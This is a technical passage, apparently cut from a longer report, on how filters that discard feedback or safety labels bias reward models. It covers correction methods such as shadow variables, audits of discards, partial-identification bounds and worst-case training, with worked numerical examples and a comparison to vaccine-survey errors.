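Feedback data would probably be harder to correct. The researchers had designed the deletions to satisfy the exclusion assumption. The reward was also the change in a severity score recorded in each patient's state, so the next state contained the information needed to work out a missing reward. In a chatbot's logs, the equivalent of the next state might be the user's next message. A user who writes "thanks" was probably happier with the answer than one who repeats the question, but many users leave without replying.

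### Whether a filter leaves a usable shadow variable

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) suggests looking for a second report on the same thing, such as a parent's report on a child when the teacher's assessment is missing. It warns that the estimation method is likely to fail if the second report only partly meets the required conditions. For feedback data, the second report could come from another rater or an AI model.

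Chen and colleagues use language models to score customer-service conversations in which the customer may not have left a rating. They advise asking the model about the service itself, such as whether it solved the problem, and leaving out the customer's history and personality, which may affect who leaves a rating, even though this can make the score a poorer predictor. They do not require the score to distinguish every possible rating, and accept a range of possible average ratings instead of a single estimate. In partly simulated tests on real conversations, these ranges were about 89% narrower than ranges calculated without the scores.

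They also found that the scores added little or nothing to predictions of who left a rating once the actual rating was known. This supports exclusion in their data, but the check requires the ratings that would normally be missing. *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* points out that when those ratings are missing, exclusion generally cannot be tested without another untestable assumption.

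Using a shadow variable that influenced the filtering can reverse the inferred verdicts. Suppose the filter deletes every rater verdict that an AI judge disagrees with, and an analyst later uses that judge as the shadow variable. The judge agrees with the rater on every retained pair, so the analyst concludes that it always does and fills in each missing verdict with the judge's choice. Every filled-in verdict is wrong, because the filter deleted only pairs on which the judge and the rater disagreed.

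Bücker proves a more general result about selection based on a score built to predict the outcome. Any feature that improves the score also affects which records survive, so it cannot satisfy exclusion. Bücker developed the proof after finding no usable shadow variable in lending data, but it also applies to filters that keep or drop comparisons according to a reward model's score. For these filters, no feature the reward model uses, such as answer length or tone, could be a shadow variable.

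The exceptions are features that predict the outcome in a way the score cannot represent. In one of Bücker's simulations, the outcome depended on the square of a feature but the score could use only linear effects, so the square was both relevant and almost perfectly excluded. A feature did not qualify if the score could represent even part of its effect, because it was then about as closely tied to selection as to the outcome. A large neural network can represent squares and many other relationships, so a filter built on one probably leaves few such features. A new human verdict on each deleted pair would be a safer choice than a second AI model trained on similar data.

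### Assuming the shape of the unfiltered data

Statisticians call a sample truncated when records outside some region are missing and both their features and their number are unknown. If they know the shape of the full distribution, they can sometimes reconstruct it from the remaining records.

Suppose harm scores in a set of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average. The developer deletes every message that scores above 1, and the retained scores average −0.29. Only a bell curve centred on 0 gives that average after such a cut. About 16% of that curve lies above 1, so the analyst can estimate that the developer deleted 16% of the messages, even with no record of the deletions.

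*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018) gives a practical method for estimating a normal distribution in many dimensions from filtered samples. The method requires a way to check whether the filter would keep any given point. A developer could provide this by publishing the filter's code, even if the discarded data had been lost.

The same paper proves that the task can be impossible when the region is unknown, even in one dimension and with unlimited data. If 80% of the distribution lies in the retained region, no method can guarantee to estimate every probability to within 10 percentage points. This is because a region can consist of many thin slices, with more slices in some places than in others. Filtering one bell curve through such a region can leave data that look like what remains of a different bell curve after filtering.

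Simple regions are easier to handle. With a single cut-off, for example, the analyst can see where the retained scores stop. Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019), in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, developed a method for bell curves that needs more data as the region becomes more complex, as measured by the extent of its boundary. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) extends the approach to other distributions and to linear regression. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for regions defined by any combination of a small, fixed number of flat boundaries, which could describe a filter with limits on length, toxicity and quality scores. However, having enough data does not always make the problem practical to solve. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for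 Learning Truncated Gaussians* (2024) studies cases in which a small sample contains enough information to find the answer but efficient algorithms need a much larger one.

All of these results depend on a known family of shapes, and prompts and answers have no such family. Even a shape that fits the retained scores perfectly may not fit the rest. In the first example, the retained scores would look the same if the population had twice as many messages above 1. Knowing the shape is also not enough if the filter can keep records with any probability instead of following a fixed boundary. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) notes that, with such a filter, even a bell-shaped outcome cannot be recovered without a shadow variable or some other restriction on the filter.

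Vote counts are more promising, because independent votes have a known distribution. If a developer keeps only pairs on which all three raters agree, and A wins 77.1% of those, the log-odds are 1.216. Dividing by three gives 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a single rater prefers A and reverses the inflation derived earlier. An analyst who knows the filtering rule can make this correction without the discarded pairs.

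The correction relies on the raters voting independently. In the earlier example of two offices with different preferences, A won 72% of the unanimous pairs, and the correction gives 58% instead of the true 60%. If the three raters had always agreed, the filter would have removed nothing, and the correction would turn a correct 60% into 53%. An analyst could detect the problem from the retained fraction f, if it is published. With independent votes and a 60% preference on every pair, 28% of pairs should survive the filter, but in the two-office example 40% would.

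### Repeating the retained judgements

Published research has a similar problem because journals are more likely to accept some results than others, and rejected studies often remain unseen. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) proposes two ways to estimate how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. One compares published studies of differing precision. The other uses systematic replications, in which researchers repeat published studies and report the results whatever they are.

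The replication method relies on the fact that, if journals published everything, a strong result followed by a weak one would be as common as the reverse, provided that the two studies were equally precise. If strong-then-weak pairs are three times as common as weak-then-strong pairs among published studies, journals were three times as likely to publish a strong result as a weak one. Andrews and Kasy use the estimated probabilities to correct published estimates and their confidence intervals.

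The same symmetry argument would apply to verdicts. Suppose a new rater judges each of the 640 retained comparisons, and let p be the share of people who prefer A on a given pair. The chance that the first rater chose A, the filter kept the verdict and the new rater chooses B is p·q_A·(1 − p). With A and B swapped, it is (1 − p)·q_B·p. The ratio of the first to the second is q_A / q_B for any p, so the result also holds for a mixture of easy and contested pairs.

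If 60% of people prefer A on every pair, new verdicts will disagree with 192 of the 480 retained verdicts for A and 96 of the 160 for B. The ratio of these two counts is 2, so the filter kept verdicts for A twice as often as verdicts for B. Counting each retained verdict for B twice gives 480 for A and 320 for B, or 60% for A. With this few verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.6 to 2.6, which puts A's corrected share between 54% and 66%.

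This is one of the few corrections an outsider could make without the developer's help, but its conditions are demanding. The labels must have a consistent meaning, such as cautious and reassuring. The new raters must resemble the original ones before any screening, and the two verdicts on a pair must be independent given the pair. If the developer removed a group of dissenting raters and the new pool includes such people, the comparison will mix the effect of the filter with the change of raters. The method gives an average ratio, which may hide differences between topics. If a filter removed every verdict on a topic, the new raters will have no pairs on that topic to judge.

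### Auditing the discards

The most dependable remedy is to examine some of the discarded records. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted 2004), Hansen and Hurwitz proposed posting questionnaires and then following up a sample of those who did not reply. Large surveys still do this. According to NORC, an American research organisation, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey contacts households by post and telephone, then draws a subsample of those that have not responded.

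Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the records, with an average of 0.70. The developer draws 200 discards at random, has people judge them, and finds an average of 0.40. The estimate for the full set is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64

The standard error of the audited average is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.035. Because discards make up only a fifth of the data, the audit contributes 0.2 × 0.035 = 0.007 to the standard error of the estimate, before any error from the retained records. An estimate based on 1,000 new unfiltered verdicts would have a standard error of about 0.015. If the retained dataset is large, auditing 200 discards can therefore give a more precise estimate than collecting 1,000 new verdicts.

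The calculation doesn't require a theory of why the filter removed records, but the audited records must be a random sample of the discards. If reviewers look only at the discards that are easiest to find, the sample may have its own bias. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel) points out that random subsampling lets analysts use ordinary measures of sampling error.

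An audit can also separate mistakes from opinions. Suppose reviewers conclude that 50 of the 200 discards were random clicks, half of them favouring the cautious answer. These were never part of the intended distribution, so the estimate should exclude them. The other 150 average 0.37 and represent 15% of the collected records, so the corrected estimate is (0.56 + 0.055) / 0.95, or about 0.65. Reviewers need evidence such as response times to identify random clicks. If they call a click random because they disagree with it, the audit will repeat the filter's error.

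The audited records can also go into the training data. If the filter keeps 8,000 of 10,000 collected records and discards 2,000, each of the 200 audited discards gets a weight of ten. Every discard had a one-in-ten chance of being audited, which restores positivity even for ties and split votes. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to about 3,600, by Kish's formula. A developer who expects to train on the audited records might therefore choose a larger audit than one who wants only a corrected average.

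Some discards may be too disturbing or too legally restricted to show to anyone. If reviewers cannot examine 40 of the 200, the unknown part of the data still falls from 20% to about 4%, but that 4% may contain the most dangerous material.

### Rerunning the filter

If the raw source still exists and the filter is a program, a developer or an outsider can run the filter again to recreate the discards and study them. Deas and colleagues, for example, used the two versions of C4 to count the documents that a published block list removed.

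The rerun should keep every record in the released dataset and no others. If it removes released records, the reconstructed filter is too strict or differs in some other way. If it keeps records that are not in the release, the developer probably applied a further filter. Analysts should check for both errors, because a filter that removes nothing would also keep every released record.

Many filters cannot be rerun in full because web pages change, companies retire the AI models that served as judges, and human reviewers may not make the same decision twice. An analyst can still apply the automated steps to a new sample from a similar source and estimate the retention probabilities for those steps, assuming the new sample resembles the old one.

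### When no log survives

The hardest case is a release that contains only prompts, pairs of answers and judgements, with no count of discarded items and no description of the filter. The table shows what each method would still need in this case.

| Method | Missing facts | Could an outsider check the main assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Heckman's two steps | Features of the discards, and a variable that affected only retention | Only partly, and only with those features |
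| Pattern-mixture model | f, and the difference between retained and discarded verdicts | No |
| Shadow variable | Its values among the discards | Relevance yes, exclusion generally no |
| Assumed shape | The rule or region, unless it is simple | Only where records survived |
| Repeated judgements | None, if retention depended only on the verdict | Partly, by comparing topics and groups of new raters |
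| Audit of discards | The discards | Yes, from how the sample was drawn |
| Rerun | The raw source and the filter | Yes, against the released records |

Heckman's method first models which records survived, so it fails when the analyst has no information about the records that were removed. Bushway and colleagues call such samples truncated and distinguish them from censored samples, in which the removed records' features are on file and only their outcomes are missing. An analyst can fit the selection and outcome equations to a truncated sample at the same time, but the estimates then rely on the assumed bell curves in place of the information that the missing features would have provided.

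The shadow-variable method needs an AI judge's choices on both the retained and the deleted pairs. Anyone can run a judge on the retained pairs and measure how often it agrees with the raters, but nobody can run it on the deleted pairs if their texts are gone. If the developer had deleted only the raters' verdicts and kept the texts, the calculation would still be possible years later, even with a judge that did not exist at the time of filtering.

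Of the methods in the table, only an assumed shape and a new set of judgements can start from the released data alone. New judgements add evidence about people's preferences instead of relying on a formula, but they can correct only the balance of verdicts on the kinds of pairs that survived the filter. To find out how many contested prompts the filter removed, or what they were about, an outsider would need the discarded data, the raw source or another sample of what the developer set out to collect.

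## Bounds when the filter is unknown

An analyst who cannot justify any single assumption about a filter can still use partial identification, which gives the range of answers compatible with the retained data instead of one estimate. Learning more about the filter narrows this range, but collecting more records that passed through it does not.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the labels in a safety dataset, and 70% of the kept labels are "harmful". The kept harmful labels are then 56% of all the labels collected (0.8 × 0.7). The share of harmful labels before filtering was 56% if all the discarded labels were "harmless", and 76% if they were all "harmful". It must lie between these limits, whichever labels the filter discarded.

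Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived these limits for surveys and applied them to a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of the 106 men with a home was therefore between 20%, if none of the 42 men they didn't find had one, and 59%, if all of them did. The researchers lost touch with 17 of 31 women, so their range was wider, from 10% to 65%.

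The width of the range always equals the missing share, so anyone who knows f can calculate it. The table shows the range for several values of f when 70% of the retained labels are harmful.

| Retained fraction f | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 69.9% | 70.1% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 85% |
| 0.38 | 26.6% | 88.6% |
| Unknown | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

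The limits are 0.7f and 1 − 0.3f. As f shrinks, they approach 0 and 1, so an outsider who does not know f can rule out almost nothing. The first row uses the f of the cleaning step in *SP^2DPO*, where the filter has little effect. The fourth row uses the f of the test set in *MER 2026*. Most labels are certain to be harmful only if f is above 71%, so publishing f can settle whether most of them are.

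An overall f can mislead an analyst who cares about one topic. If a filter keeps 95% of messages about cooking and 30% of those about weapons, the range for weapons is 70 points wide, even if the filter removes few messages overall. The Minneapolis data had a milder version of this problem. Men who had once held better-paid jobs were harder to find again, so Manski's range was 31 points wide for men whose best job had paid $50 a week and 43 points for those whose best job had paid $600.

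Comparisons between topics also become less certain. Suppose f is 0.8 for each of two topics, and the retained labels are 70% harmful on one and 40% on the other. The true share could be anywhere from 56% to 76% on the first topic and from 32% to 52% on the second. The first topic has a higher share of harmful messages in every case, but the difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 44.

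Sampling error widens these bounds further. Imbens and Manski, in *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, point out that the true value cannot be near both ends of a wide range at once, so the analyst needs only a one-sided margin at each end. With 1,000 collected labels and f at 0.8, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 53.4% to 78.2%, and most of that width comes from the missing labels.

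### A limit on the selection ratio

Outsiders often don't know f but may be willing to assume that the filter was not extremely selective. Selectivity can be measured by the selection ratio, R, which is the largest retention probability divided by the smallest. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, show how to bound an average when the retention probabilities are unknown but lie between two given limits. They applied the method to needles collected by a syringe programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

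Take 100 retained labels, 70 of them harmful, and suppose R is at most 2. Each retained label then stands for some number of collected labels, and no label stands for more than twice as many as another. The harmful share is lowest if every harmless label counts double:

70 / (70 + 2 × 30) = 53.8%

It is highest if every harmful label counts double:

2 × 70 / (2 × 70 + 30) = 82.4%

The retained fraction does not appear in either calculation, because a Hájek estimate depends only on the ratio between weights.

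For scores on a scale, the analyst has to find the weights that move the average furthest in each direction. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, do this quickly by sorting the scores, giving the larger weight to every score above a cut-off, and trying each cut-off in turn. Suppose four retained helpfulness scores are 1, 2, 4 and 5, with an average of 3. With R at 2, doubling the weight of only the 5 gives an average of 3.4, doubling the weights of the 4 and the 5 gives 3.5, and doubling those of the top three gives 3.3. So the upper limit is 3.5, and by symmetry the lower limit is 2.5.

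In a Bradley-Terry comparison the range is even simpler. Filtering adds ln(q_A / q_B) to the log-odds, and R keeps that shift between −ln R and ln R. So

true gap = learned gap ± ln R, at most

If A wins 70% of the retained verdicts, the learned gap is 0.847. With R at 2, the true gap is between 0.154 and 1.540, so people prefer A. Filtering could have reversed the preference only if R reached the observed odds of 70/30, or 2.33. The corresponding threshold is 1.5 for a 60/40 split and 9 for a 90/10 split.

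Reinforcement learning magnifies the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. If the true gap is 0.154, the best policy writes B about once in six responses. If the true gap is 1.540, it writes B about once in five million. A developer who only picks the higher-scoring of two answers would pick A in either case. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *feasible set* for the rewards compatible with the feedback. It also considers how the intended use of a reward affects what the data must determine.

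For a yes-or-no label, the result depends only on the average retention probability for each label, so a few records that the filter would always drop do not make the range infinite. But a single R fits some filters badly. Under three-rater unanimity, the filter is 2.25 times as likely to keep a verdict for A as one for B if raters favor A 60 to 40, and 81 times as likely if they favor A 90 to 10. An R large enough for the second pair would make the range for the first too wide to be useful. When the rule is known to be unanimity, the vote-count correction works better.

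### What narrows the range

According to Tudball and colleagues, a limit on R often gives implausibly wide bounds, even when the limit is reasonable. They narrow the bounds with facts about the population, such as the response rate, the averages of recorded features, or the direction in which a feature affects selection.

Knowing the direction of the filter's bias can narrow the bounds a great deal. *Partial identification in ILSA studies of educational achievement* (Cortes, Dominitz and Romero, 2025) gives an example from international school tests. If 80% of sampled students take part and 69% of those tested are proficient, the true rate is between 55% and 75%. If absent students do no better than those who took part, the upper limit falls to 69%. If they do exactly as well, the rate is 69%. Each successive assumption narrows the range but is a stronger claim about students who were not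 tested.

The same steps work for the safety labels.

| What the analyst knows or assumes | Range for the harmful share |
|---|---|
| R is at most 2 | 53.8% to 82.4% |
| R is at most 1.5 | 60.9% to 77.8% |
| f is 0.8 and R is at most 1.5 | 60.9% to 76% |
| f is 0.8 and the discards are no more harmful than the rest | 56% to 70% |
| R is at most 1.5 and the discards are no more harmful than the rest | 60.9% to 70% |

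Even if the logs are gone, someone who worked on the filter may remember its direction. For example, reviewers who deleted labels they considered overcautious will probably remember that they were not deleting "harmless" labels.

In *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities*, Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) instead use assumptions about the shape of the unfiltered data. The weights that produce the extreme answers often imply an oddly shaped population, which the analyst can rule out. Suppose retained scores are spread evenly over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and R is at most 2. The highest possible average is 3.43, which requires scores of 4 and 5 to each be twice as common in the population as each lower score, with a sudden jump between 3 and 4.

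One shape they consider is log-concavity, which on a five-point scale means that the ratio of each score's frequency to that of the score below never rises. This rules out the jump, where the ratio would go from 1 to 2. The highest average is then 3.35, reached when the frequencies rise by a constant ratio from score 1 to score 4, and the full range narrows from 2.57–3.43 to 2.65–3.35. Symmetry, another of their shapes, would narrow the range to exactly 3, because all five scores occur and 3 is the only possible centre. That precision comes entirely from the assumption, since the average would be 3 however lopsided the retained scores were.

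Shape assumptions are of little use for most feedback. If each label is either harmful or harmless, the population has only two frequencies, so log-concavity rules nothing out and symmetry would mean a 50/50 split. Shape assumptions are more useful for harm scores or helpfulness ratings, if there is some reason to expect a particular shape.

### Training for the worst case

A range for one average does not tell a developer how to train a model. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, choose the model whose loss is smallest in the worst population compatible with the data and a limit on the filter. They call their limit conditional Γ-biased sampling. For every set of recorded features x and every outcome y, it requires that

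retention probability given x and y / average retention probability given x

lie between 1/Γ and Γ. The filter can favour some features over others as strongly as it likes. Γ restricts only how much retention depends on the outcome among records with the same features. When Γ is 1 there is no such dependence, and ordinary training is enough for a flexible model.

Γ compares a record's retention probability with an average, while R compares the largest with the smallest. Among records with the same features, a Γ of 2 therefore allows an R of up to 4, and an R of 2 guarantees that Γ is at most 2. With 70% harmful labels, a Γ of 2 gives a range of 40% to 85%, much wider than the range for an R of 2. The majority could reverse once Γ reaches 1.67 or R reaches 2.33. Comparing published limits therefore requires checking which measure each one uses.

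Suppose three equally common kinds of outcome give a model losses of 1, 2 and 6, for an average of 3. If Γ is 2, each kind could be anywhere from half to twice as common in the true population as in the retained data. In the worst case, the kind with the largest loss is twice as common and the other two are half as common, so the average loss is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 6) / 3 = 4.5.

Finding the worst records again after every change to the model would be awkward. Sahoo and colleagues avoid this with a result that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 for measuring financial risk. It turns the problem into ordinary training with a new loss:

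L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)·α + (Γ − 1/Γ)·max(L − α, 0)

L is the usual loss on a record, and α is a threshold that training also adjusts. When Γ is 2, the three terms are 0.5L, 0.5α and 1.5 times any amount by which L exceeds α.

The first term counts every record at the lowest weight the limit allows. The third adds extra weight to records with losses above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the third term, so the second term increases with the threshold to offset this. In the example, any α between 2 and 6 gives an average of 4.5, the worst-case loss, while an α of 1 or 7 gives 5. Training therefore leads to a threshold that separates the highest third of the losses from the rest. In general, the share of losses above the threshold is 1/(Γ + 1).

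The right threshold depends on the features, because some kinds of record are harder to predict. Sahoo and colleagues train two neural networks together, one that makes the predictions and one that gives the threshold α for each x. If the first network is flexible enough, the best predictions don't depend on how common each x is in the intended distribution, as long as each x has some chance of appearing in the retained data. If that network is too simple, the developer also has to weight the records to match the intended distribution.

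### Why the limit should be conditional

Much earlier work on worst-case training limits how far each record's retention probability can differ from the average for the whole dataset. One disadvantage of this unconditional limit is that it has to be loose enough to cover differences between topics that the analyst can already see.

For the earlier filter that kept 90% of medicine messages and 30% of weapons messages, an overall R would have to be at least 3. If 30% of the retained messages are labeled harmful, an R of 3 puts the harmful share before filtering between 12.5% and 56.3%. An analyst might instead know that each topic should make up half the data, and assume that within a topic the filter kept neither label more than 1.25 times as often as the other. The harmful share would then be 16.7% to 23.8% for medicines, 54.5% to 65.2% for weapons, and 35.6% to 44.5% overall, compared with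 a true overall share of 40%.

The unconditional limit can also protect against the wrong kind of error. In an example from Sahoo and colleagues, three quarters of the records belong to group 1, where the outcome is 10 or −10, and the rest belong to group 0, where it is 4 or −4. In both groups, two thirds of the retained outcomes are positive. The filter may have removed negative outcomes, so a cautious analyst would move both predictions towards zero. The table shows what the two methods predict under squared-error loss.

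| Γ | Conditional: group 0 | Conditional: group 1 | Unconditional: group 0 | Unconditional: group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The unconditional method never changes the prediction for group 0. Group 1 has larger errors, so the worst case under that limit is mainly a population with more of group 1. But the model already makes a separate prediction for each group, so guarding against a change in the groups' proportions has no benefit. At a Γ of 1.5, the method predicts a higher value for group 0 than for group 1, although the groups differ only in scale.

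An unconditional method for preference data could similarly concentrate its worst-case protection on difficult prompts. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains for the worst case over changes in the mix of prompts, which would be more relevant to a filter that removes examples by topic than to one that removes them by verdict.

### A sketch for reward models

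Sahoo and colleagues got encouraging results when they tested their method on hospital records and health surveys, but they did not test it on reward models. A developer could try it by treating the prompt and both answers as x and the verdict as y. The usual loss would be the reward model's −log P(winner preferred to loser). A second network would estimate α from the prompt and answers without seeing which answer won. The developer would then minimise the new loss on the retained comparisons.

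If A wins 70% of the retained verdicts for a single pair and Γ is 1.25, A's true share is between 62.5% and 76%. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is 62.5%, the share closest to an even split, so the gap falls from 0.847 to 0.511. Once Γ reaches 1.67, an even split is possible and the gap becomes zero. With a limit on R instead, the method would subtract ln R from each gap, down to a minimum of zero.

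A gap of zero leaves the starting model's odds between the two answers unchanged, so the developer would train the language model only on preferences strong enough to survive the assumed filter. This default is cautious for matters of style, but less obviously so if the starting model tends to give dangerous answers, because the developer would also be ignoring weak evidence that people object to them.

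The proof assumes continuous outcomes, but verdicts are binary. The formula still gives the correct worst-case loss in the example above, but the paper's finite-sample guarantees do not carry over automatically. The shrunken gaps also may not add up in the way the Bradley-Terry model requires. If A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, then A leads C by 1.6. With R at 2, these gaps shrink to 0.107, 0.107 and 0.907. No set of rewards produces all three, so a reward model can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on how common each kind of pair is in the intended distribution.

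Large networks can also memorise their training data. The loss on every retained record then approaches zero, and so does the worst-case loss, which leaves the method no loss to minimise. Sahoo and colleagues stop training early to reduce this problem.

They also point out that this method conflicts with methods designed for wrong labels, which give less weight to records with large losses because those records may be errors. This method gives them more weight because they may represent many missing records. A verdict that contradicts the reward model could be a careless click or one of the few dissenting opinions that the filter missed. The developer has to decide which is more likely before choosing a method.

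The closest method that has been tested is DPO-PRO, a version of direct preference optimisation introduced in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025). It holds prompts and answers fixed and considers the worst case only for the preference on each pair. If q is the estimated share of people who prefer answer A, it allows the true share to be anywhere within √(ρ·q(1 − q)) of q, where ρ sets the degree of caution. With q at 70% and ρ at 0.03, the range is 62% to 78%. Kim and colleagues argue that broader methods, which allow the whole distribution of prompts, answers and preferences to change, are too cautious because they account for very unlikely prompts.

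DPO-PRO needs an estimate of q for each pair, taken from several votes or an AI judge's probabilities. If a pair has only one verdict, q is 0 or 1, so the allowed deviation is zero and the method becomes ordinary direct preference optimisation. It therefore gives no protection on many human datasets unless the developer first softens the labels, for example by replacing 1 with 0.9.

The experiments show that DPO-PRO's caution can worsen results when the preferences are clean. In one, a language model wrote scoring rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme, and GPT-4o-mini compared these rules with those in the training data. With clean preferences, DPO-PRO won 35% of the comparisons and the ordinary method won 55%. When the researchers mixed in 30% reversed preferences, DPO-PRO won 64% and the ordinary method won 45%. On UltraFeedback, with the same judge, DPO-PRO did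 slightly worse than the ordinary method with clean preferences or 30% reversals, and slightly better with 60%.

Reversing preferences at random moves the preferences for every pair towards an even split, and past it if more than half are reversed, whereas a filter may favour one kind of answer throughout the dataset. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how worst-case training would perform on filtered comparisons.

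### Choosing R or Γ

R and Γ can't be estimated from the retained data, and Sahoo and colleagues describe the lack of a rule for choosing Γ as a key limitation of their work. Published counts from filters give some idea of typical retention ratios. The standard recipe that López-Ávila and colleagues examined would have dropped a fifth of the harmful prompts. If it dropped no harmless ones, it would have kept harmless prompts 1.25 times as often as harmful ones. The C4 block list kept other text about 1.5 times as often as text classified as African American Language, and the last step in *MAPES* kept truthfulness pairs about 2.4 times as often as helpfulness pairs. These last two ratios compare retention between kinds of text or pair, not between verdicts, so they are only a rough guide to how strongly a filter might depend on the judgement itself.

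A developer with preference datasets from two vendors can run a more direct check by training on one, testing on the other, and seeing which values of Γ help in both directions. Sahoo and colleagues suggest doing this with patient data from two hospitals. The check would show roughly how large Γ must be to cover the difference between the vendors, but both may have applied the same filter, which the check would miss.

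Another option is to use the effects of recorded features to judge how large the effects of unrecorded ones could be. If knowing the topic changes a record's estimated retention probability by a factor of 1.5, the analyst might ask whether any unrecorded feature could plausibly matter more. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) addresses a related difficulty. Its formula for the largest possible bias depends on a technical quantity that few people could guess, so the paper re-expresses that quantity as the strength of a hidden factor's effect on selection. As the paper notes, the analysis links assumptions to bias but does not show how plausible the assumptions are.

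Analysts can also report the breakdown value, the amount of selection at which a conclusion fails, instead of choosing a value for R. For a single comparison, the breakdown value of R is the odds among the retained verdicts. For a whole dataset, an outsider could report what proportion of pairs keep the same preferred response at an R of 1.5, 2 or 3. A calibrated reward model is enough for this, since a preference holds at an R of 2 if the model gives it a probability above two thirds.

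*Sensitivity to missing data assumptions* (Kline and Santos, 2013) developed breakdown values for survey data with missing answers. Kline and Santos measure selection by the largest gap between the distributions of missing and observed outcomes among people with the same recorded traits. For a yes-or-no label, this gap is the difference between the share of yes labels in the missing data and the share in the observed data. If f is 0.5 and 70% of the retained labels are harmful, the majority reverses only if the harmful share among the discards is below 30%, so the breakdown value is 40 points. If f is 0.8, no difference is large enough to reverse the majority. They compare the breakdown value to a p-value because readers can apply their own standard to it.

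The study applied the method to American census data in which about a quarter of weekly earnings were missing. The finding that the financial return to schooling rose between 1980 and 1990 held under fairly strong selection, except among the lowest earners, but conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very fragile. To judge how much selection was realistic, the study used a 1973 survey linked to tax records, which showed what people with missing answers had earned. People with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to have missing answers, and the pattern varied between demographic groups. Auditing discarded feedback data would provide the same kind of check.

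### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Many researchers consider bounds like these too wide to be useful. Kline and Santos note that worst-case bounds allow for kinds of selection that most researchers would find implausible, and that the approach has not been popular. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) object in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* that analysts choose limits such as Γ ad hoc, which can make the bounds far too loose. Their method bounds a model's loss in the full population without such a limit, but it needs complete population data on some of the features that drove selection, and the averages and variances of the rest. It also assumes that selection does not depend on the outcome once all those features are known. An outsider with a filtered preference dataset rarely has this population data, and a filter that deletes ties or disputed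 verdicts violates the assumption.

The objection is strongest when a developer wants one set of rewards for every pair. With R at 2, worst-case training would ignore every preference weaker than two to one, which could be a large part of a dataset with many close preferences. If the filter was harmless, the developer would have discarded good evidence, much as DPO-PRO performed worse on clean preferences. It therefore makes sense to train an ordinary model as well and compare the two on unfiltered judgements, even if there are only a few hundred.

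Bounds can still guide decisions without entering the training loss. Suppose a safety classifier is calibrated to its retained labels and R is at most 2. Most people in the intended distribution would then call a message harmful if it scores above 67% and harmless if it scores below 33%. Between those scores, the retained data can't determine which label most people would choose. A developer could send these messages to human reviewers or spend the budget for new, unfiltered labels on them. If missing a harmful message is much worse than a false alarm, the developer could block everything above 33%. A record of how often the filter kept each label could spare reviewers most of this work. If it showed that R was at most 1.2, the uncertain range would be only 45% to 55%.

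## Field tests in surveys and lending

Corrections for missing data rest on assumptions that researchers cannot test with the retained data. Occasionally, though, they can check whether a correction worked by comparing its result with an independent record. The clearest cases come from surveys, where most people invited never reply, and from lending, where lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

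### Surveys of vaccine uptake

In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, counted first doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count. All three surveys had already weighted their respondents to match the population on some traits.

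| Survey | Responses per round | Main traits used for weighting | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 | Age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, state | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 | Age, gender, education, race, region, income and, in some rounds, party | 4.2 points |

By the end of May, the Facebook survey's estimate of vaccination was 70% and the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The CDC's count may be wrong, but a 5% error would still leave the Facebook survey 14 to 20 points too high. The Facebook survey's margin of error was too small to see on a chart. The Axios–Ipsos survey's much wider margins included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

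The choice of weights explains part of the Facebook error. Even after weighting, the sample's share of people without a four-year degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and those people were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse survey did weight by education and race, and it was almost as far off.

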